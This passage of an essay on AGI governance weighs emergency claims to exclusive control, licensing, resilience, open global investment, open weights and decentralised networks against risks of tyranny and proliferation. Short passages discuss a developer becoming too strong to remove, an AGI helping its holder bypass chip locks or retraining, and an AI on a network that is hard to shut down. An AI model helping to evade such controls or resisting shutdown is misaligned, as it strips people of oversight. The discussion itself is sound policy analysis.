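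Erman and Furendal distinguish between kinds of authority and kinds of decision, so they don't require a vote on everything. A body that sets the aims of policy needs a stronger democratic basis than one that carries them out. A coalition might therefore strengthen its claim to legitimacy by letting a more representative assembly decide whether to build AGI, what it should be for and how to share the benefits, while the coalition's engineers choose the methods. But the assembly would need some way to stop a coalition that ignored it, and would have little chance of doing so once only the coalition had AGI.

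### The emergency defence

Supporters of exclusive control may reply that none of this matters in an emergency. If AGI could soon kill everyone, somebody has to act before eight billion people can agree on who should do it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard and survives by breaking into a stranger's empty cabin, eating the food and burning the furniture. Almost everyone thinks the hiker acted rightly, but the hiker should pay for the damage and has no right to stay when the weather clears.

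An exclusive AGI developer would need to meet similar conditions. The danger would have to be serious and close, with no time to ask permission. The developer could take only as much power as it needed, and would have to give it back. People have debated for years how to control AGI, so a government that never tried to consult other countries couldn't easily claim it had no time. A company that helped start the race would also have a weaker excuse than the hiker, who didn't cause the blizzard.

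In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a particular crisis such as a war, usually at the senate's request. The dictator outranked all other officials but had to step down within six months. Tradition holds that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, did so in about two weeks and went back to his farm. Machiavelli later defended the dictatorship because dictators served briefly and could not abolish the state's other institutions.

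These arrangements separated the person who declared the emergency from the one who gained power from it, and left other people able to enforce the time limit. A dictator's soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and rival nobles were waiting to resume their offices. By the first century BC, many soldiers depended on their generals for money and land. Sulla captured Rome with his own army and in 82 BC became dictator with no time limit. He eventually resigned, but only because he chose to. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him because they could find no other way to remove him.

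An AGI developer might take much less time than Caesar did to become too strong to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts with a tenth of the combined strength of everyone who might force it to step down, and that its relative strength doubles every three months. After *t* months it has 0.1 × 2^(*t*/3) times their strength, so it overtakes them after 3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 months. If its authority ran for five years, it would already have been too strong to remove for more than four years when the deadline came.

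A Roman term of six months would work better. The developer would have 40 per cent of the others' strength when the term ended, so they could still make it stop. But if they renewed the term once, the developer would have 160 per cent of their strength by the end of the second term. They would have only one real chance to refuse, when the developer had probably done nothing alarming and could plausibly ask for a little longer to finish its safety work.

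A fixed date therefore protects people only if someone else can enforce it throughout the term. The switches and split keys in MacAskill's plan are meant to give other governments that ability. Another approach is to make the power lapse automatically, for example with chips that stop working unless several countries renew their permission every few weeks. The developer would then have to act openly to keep its power, although an AGI might help it replace the chips or bypass their locks.

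Designers could also train the AGI to disobey its holder after the deadline. This would be a strong safeguard if it were reliable, but the holder might retrain the system, so outsiders would need enough access to check for that. If nobody can enforce the deadline, an emergency may excuse the developer for taking power, but people have no good reason to expect the developer to stop using that excuse.

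### Whether independent developers have a better claim

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that the same objection applies to letting anyone build AGI. An independent developer who succeeds may change or end everyone's life without anyone's authorisation. The people at risk have not consented, and they have no vote in the developer's decisions. Raz's test doesn't help the developer either, since willingness to ignore the rules is hardly evidence of better judgement. If the system gave its builder a decisive strategic advantage, the builder would dominate everyone else just as a monopolist would.

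Defenders of independent development can answer that a monopolist tells other people what they may not do, whereas an independent developer gives no orders. On this view, a developer who claims no right to bind others doesn't need legitimacy, even if the work puts them in danger. A careless driver also endangers other people without claiming to govern them.

This is correct, but it helps independent developers less than it seems to. The careless driver still wrongs the people he endangers, and building AGI without permission can be a grave wrong even if it is not a usurpation. The distinction also becomes less clear as the effects become harder to escape. Someone who floods a valley decides where its inhabitants will live, just as an official who orders them to leave does. A developer whose AGI transformed the economy within a year would have made a similar decision for billions of people.

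A government that could restrict AGI development but leaves everyone free to pursue it has made a choice on its citizens' behalf, and they may reasonably want a say in it. With many independent developers, no single person may have much power over the result, but the public may have no more control than under a monopoly. By Hibbard's argument, if designing superhuman AI makes someone humanity's agent whether they like it or not, independent developers owe the public transparency just as government laboratories do.

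The symmetry reply doesn't make a monopoly legitimate, since two parties can both lack the right to do something. An exclusive developer claims both a right to stop others from building AGI and a right to build it itself, and it would need to justify each separately. Locke thought that even without a government, anyone may restrain a person who threatens innocent people. Simmons allows that a state with no right to its subjects' obedience may still stop a murderer. A government or coalition could therefore be justified in stopping a dangerous AGI project without everyone's consent, if it had good evidence of the danger and used no more force than it needed.

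Even if the danger of AGI justifies stopping others from building it, that wouldn't entitle the enforcer to build it. A police officer who takes a bomb from a criminal has no right to set it off, even carefully and for a good purpose. The same danger is a reason to stop the authorised developer too, unless its project is much safer or people have actually agreed to it.

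## Arrangements with more than one developer

A government with good grounds to stop dangerous AGI projects has options other than a monopoly or letting anyone build. It could license several developers, or leave development alone and prepare society for the results. AGI companies could also sell their shares worldwide, publish their models, or give way to a network that nobody owns. All these arrangements face the same four problems: someone may use AGI to kill large numbers of people, someone may use it to seize power, some developers will ignore the rules, and most of the people affected may have no say.

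### Licensing several developers

American drug companies can't sell a new medicine until they have tested it and the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation and ask whether it would suit frontier models. Any number of developers could hold licences if they met the same standard. But a regulator would struggle to define the product, since customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to other software. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the risks, either.

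In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice support a tiered federal licensing system like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 invited companies to share frontier models with federal evaluators but ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 that same month and later said they had approved it. A licensing law would also have to survive in court. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) find that the US Constitution significantly limits what the government can do, partly because it protects free speech.

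The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think licensing would fail and would do harm even if it worked. They argued in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that malicious developers would not apply. Regulators could search data centres for them, but the search would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, took only 384 chips and 60 days to train. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost below $1 million, which is correct at the lowest chip rental price they give, but at the highest it would have been about $2.3 million. They concluded that licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

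A 44-fold fall in compute over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold annual fall for recent AI, so regulators may have less time than the older trend suggests. But Falcon was well behind GPT-4, and even a delay of a few years could be useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect licensing to concentrate AI in a few companies. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all. A handful of developers would decide what people may discuss with a chatbot and could influence their opinions on a huge scale. Employers who screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person. If that model wrongly rejects a fifth of good candidates, a good candidate who applies to five of these employers has a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected by all five. With five models whose errors were independent, the chance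 would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. Shared hiring errors are therefore a strong objection to issuing one licence but a much weaker one to issuing five.

Like Howard's objections, the complaints about enforcement and concentration are consistent with each other only if the rule mainly keeps out law-abiding developers. Suppose 90 law-abiding groups and 10 malicious ones could build a dangerous model, and licensing stops 80 of the law-abiding groups but only 5 of the malicious ones. A third of the remaining groups would be malicious, up from a tenth, but the number of malicious groups would have halved. Whether this made the public safer would depend on how much the 80 excluded groups would have contributed to its defence.

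Several licensed developers could expose one another's abuses, and a government could avoid depending on a single one for its army. Having several would protect people less if they all took orders from the same government. The licensing board would also hold the power that Howard feared. Citizens could influence the board through elections, but foreigners could not. To stop developers who never applied for a licence, officials would need much the same monitoring of chips as they would to enforce a ban.

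Governments could also set common rules without issuing licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) recommends technical and behavioural standards, enforced by a dedicated regulator. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a new AI regulator might duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It favours independent audits and reports of harmful incidents, from which officials could learn about the risks without drastically increasing their staff. Incident reports work well when people can learn from small accidents, but they would come too late if the first serious accident were a catastrophe.

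### Strengthening society's defences

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had prepared no other defence would then suffer more.

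Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to escalate. A government that limits chip exports will find that people can still download capable models, so it will want to restrict open weights. It will then find that people can pay to use closed models, so it will want to approve each release. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is computer security. After the first internet worms, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have used them effectively because they know their own systems better than attackers do. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening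 orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

A biological attacker has to complete several steps, so defenders can compensate for AI's help with one step by making others harder. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one would-be attacker in ten can now find out how to make a dangerous germ, and AI makes this information available to all of them. Attacks would become ten times as likely to succeed. If three new defences each halved the chance of completing a different later step, they would together divide the chance of success by eight, so attacks would be 1.25 times as likely to succeed as before. But an AGI might help with the later steps too.

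Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet attacks did real damage, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium is less convincing, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. However, the need for chips offers no protection once a developer publishes a model of similar ability a few months later.

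Resilience protects against unauthorised developers better than any other arrangement, because a hospital computer whose flaws have been fixed resists an attack no matter who built the attacker's model. Legislators would pay for it through ordinary budgets, so citizens would have their usual say. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected it, because it needs cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Resilience also does little to stop someone with a decisive strategic advantage from seizing power. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which AI resembles earlier inventions as the median outcome, not a certainty. Their case for relying mainly on resilience is much weaker if AGI soon leads to superintelligence.

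### Open global investment

In 2025 Bostrom proposed an arrangement he calls open global investment. One or more companies would build AGI under their home government's rules, and individuals, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. The companies could also put data centres in several countries, which would make them harder to seize.

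Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several. If there were only one, governments would help it outpace or buy its rivals, and it would face all the objections to exclusive control. Having several companies would be closer to the present situation.

Bostrom prefers this to an institution invented for AGI because property law is well established. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of the companies, which would give them a reason to oppose confiscation. A rival country could buy a share of the profits while pursuing its own project, although Bostrom expects that owning a share would reduce the country's urgency only slightly.

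Bostrom also thinks the arrangement could be fairer than an American state project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share control equally and nobody else has any, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project that they alone controlled would score about 0.96. He suggests that worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly lower but still extremely unequal.

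Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control, however. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1 per cent of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but founders would have reason to resist losing control. Even with one vote per share, people would have influence in proportion to their wealth, which fails Christiano's test of an equal say.

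The companies could refuse to sell dangerous services, and the government could ban their sale. But a company that gave up a profitable product might lose the business to a competitor, and developers elsewhere could ignore the arrangement. The protection against tyranny also depends on courts that can enforce shareholders' rights. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could defy the courts, and so could a government that sent soldiers to a company's data centres. The promise not to nationalise protects investors from the government, but it removes one way for the government to stop a company's leaders from seizing power.

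### Publishing the weights

Anyone with enough chips can use an open-weight model as they like, which shareholders can't do with their company's model. The dispute over open-weight models became urgent in July 2026, after Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

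*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. It argues that competition would lower prices, spread the gains from AI, and free customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It accepts that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers would find and repair flaws. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, according to Truthout. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to refuse.

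Amodei replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted governments to keep powerful chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

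Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The tests would have to be global because a dangerous model could come from anywhere. He thought China might agree to them, since biological weapons threaten it too.

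Mandatory testing would achieve little unless developers had to act on a bad result. When a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter and monitor how people use the model, as Anthropic did with Fable. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a regulator would have to test it without those safeguards and forbid its release if it was dangerous. Amodei's policy could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open models without banning all open models.

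Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging cheaper competitors, and that OpenAI is said to be lobbying against open weights although it signed the letter. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells the chips people need to run open models. In August, the White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

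Bostrom had analysed the underlying conflict in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he meant the prompt publication of code, algorithms and research, which reveals more than weights do. He thought it would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI but would also narrow the gap between competitors, making it harder for the leader to pause for safety work or accept a safer design that ran more slowly.

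Bostrom doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw. Even a balance of power among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. Bostrom was much more favourable to openness about safety methods, goals and governance, which lets outsiders check a project without helping them overtake it.

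Bostrom thought the effect of openness on small groups would depend on what limits progress. If developers compete in secret, each must make every discovery itself, which gives a large laboratory a disproportionate advantage. If they share everything except one final insight, each group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people competes with ten groups of 10, and that under secrecy each one's chance is proportional to the square of its size. The small groups together would have about a 9 per cent chance of winning under secrecy and a 50 per cent chance with shared research. But if compute is the limit, openness leaves influence with whoever can afford the most chips.

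Truthout raises a similar objection to the July letter. People can download a model, but a few corporations still own the chips and data centres needed to use it on a large scale. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead these markets, all signed the letter. Suppose each copy of a published AGI needed eight specialised chips. With the same model, a university with 16 chips could run two artificial workers, while a company with 100,000 could run 12,500.

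Publication would still help the university, because the company couldn't cut off its access or secretly change its copy. This would remove one means of domination, but not the advantage of owning more machines. Criminals would also get a permanent copy, and their victims would have no say in whether to publish.

### AGI on a decentralised network

If AGI could run on many people's ordinary computers, the owners of data centres would have less of an advantage. Goertzel and Pitt favoured open development intuitively, but Goertzel has since argued in detail for one form of it in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He is developing Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve. It would run on ASI Chain, a network based on a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers so that nobody can alter it without being noticed). Goertzel organises his case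 around seven "hinges", conditions that determine whether open or closed development is safer.

1. AGI will not need giant data centres. Governments will therefore have no chokepoint to monitor and no way to enforce a pause.
2. AGI will spread whatever they do, so people can choose only between safer and more dangerous ways for it to spread.
3. People can read Hyperon's chains of reasoning and the programs it writes. They can notice dangerous behaviour and follow its improvements, whether it improves slowly or quickly.
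4. A thief can copy the software but not the living network, with its shared knowledge, cooperating programs and records of whom to trust. A stolen copy is therefore much less capable.
5. The network improves faster as more people join, so stolen copies fall further behind.
6. Thousands of participants can watch for attacks and repair the damage together.
7. The participants govern the network jointly, within constitutional limits, so it serves wider interests than a company or a state would.

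Goertzel concludes that such a network protects against catastrophe better than a secretive company or the release of ordinary weights, which anyone can copy and retrain.

The argument's first step is a prediction about a system that doesn't exist yet. If the first AGI comes from a large data centre, as today's frontier models do, governments will have something to monitor, and it will not follow that AGI must spread.

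Whether stolen copies would fall behind depends on how quickly ability grows with the size of the network. Suppose ability is proportional to size raised to a power *a*. A group with a hundredth of the network's resources would then have 0.01ᵃ of its ability. That is 1 per cent if *a* is 1, 10 per cent if *a* is 0.5, and 63 per cent if *a* is 0.1. Goertzel gives no measurement of this relationship. He admits that an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network might let a terrorist group make a weapon that killed most of humanity, and that a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself.

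He also describes governance as an unsolved problem, because the richest participants could capture the votes. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) share this worry in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, although they support decentralisation and had funding from a company in the field. Many blockchain projects give votes to whoever holds their tokens, so an organised group could buy control. One person can also pose as many voters. Participants have to learn about a dangerous discovery to vote on it, and if each of 1,000 voters independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 63 per cent. An AI that ran on such a network might also be difficult to shut down.

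Goertzel hopes to prevent capture by giving more weight to participants with good reputations and limiting what the majority may do. This might stop a rich buyer from taking control, but somebody has to decide how people earn a reputation. Participants would have more say than they do over a private company, but everyone else would still depend on their decisions. The participants also may not be typical. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 people in blockchain-governed organisations, in which 79 per cent were men aged 20 to 40.

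### Tyranny against proliferation

| Arrangement | Does it limit catastrophic misuse? | Does it prevent a seizure of power? | Does it survive developers who ignore it? | Who has a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several licensed developers | Yes, if they guard their weights | Partly, if they are independent | Only with close monitoring of chips | Citizens of the licensing country |
| Stronger defences | Partly, but less against new germs | Very little | Yes | Citizens, through ordinary politics |
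| Open global investment | Only through the home government's rules | Partly, while courts can enforce shareholders' rights | No | Shareholders, mostly the rich |
| Published weights | No | Partly, but chips stay concentrated | Yes, because it excludes nobody | Users, but not those they harm |
| Decentralised network | Only if stolen copies are weak | Partly, if nobody captures the votes | Not if a state builds a stronger rival | Participants |

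Governments could combine some of these arrangements. For example, they could license the leading developers, use the time gained to build stronger defences, and allow the release of older models once those defences were ready. This would work as long as a model slightly behind the frontier was safe enough to publish and still useful against an abusive leader. With AGI, such a model might not exist, because a system strong enough to help the public resist a tyrant could also be strong enough to help a terrorist.

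Published weights and decentralised networks do most to answer the tyranny objection, because no company or official can take the technology away from everyone else. However, they allow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more and more holders. Licensing keeps the number of holders small by letting a government choose them, but the fewer licences the government issues, the closer the arrangement comes to a monopoly. Open global investment spreads the profits widely but leaves the model with the company, so it also limits proliferation at the risk of tyranny. Stronger defences make the open arrangements less dangerous by reducing the harm from proliferation, but they offer little protection against a developer that has already become too powerful to resist.
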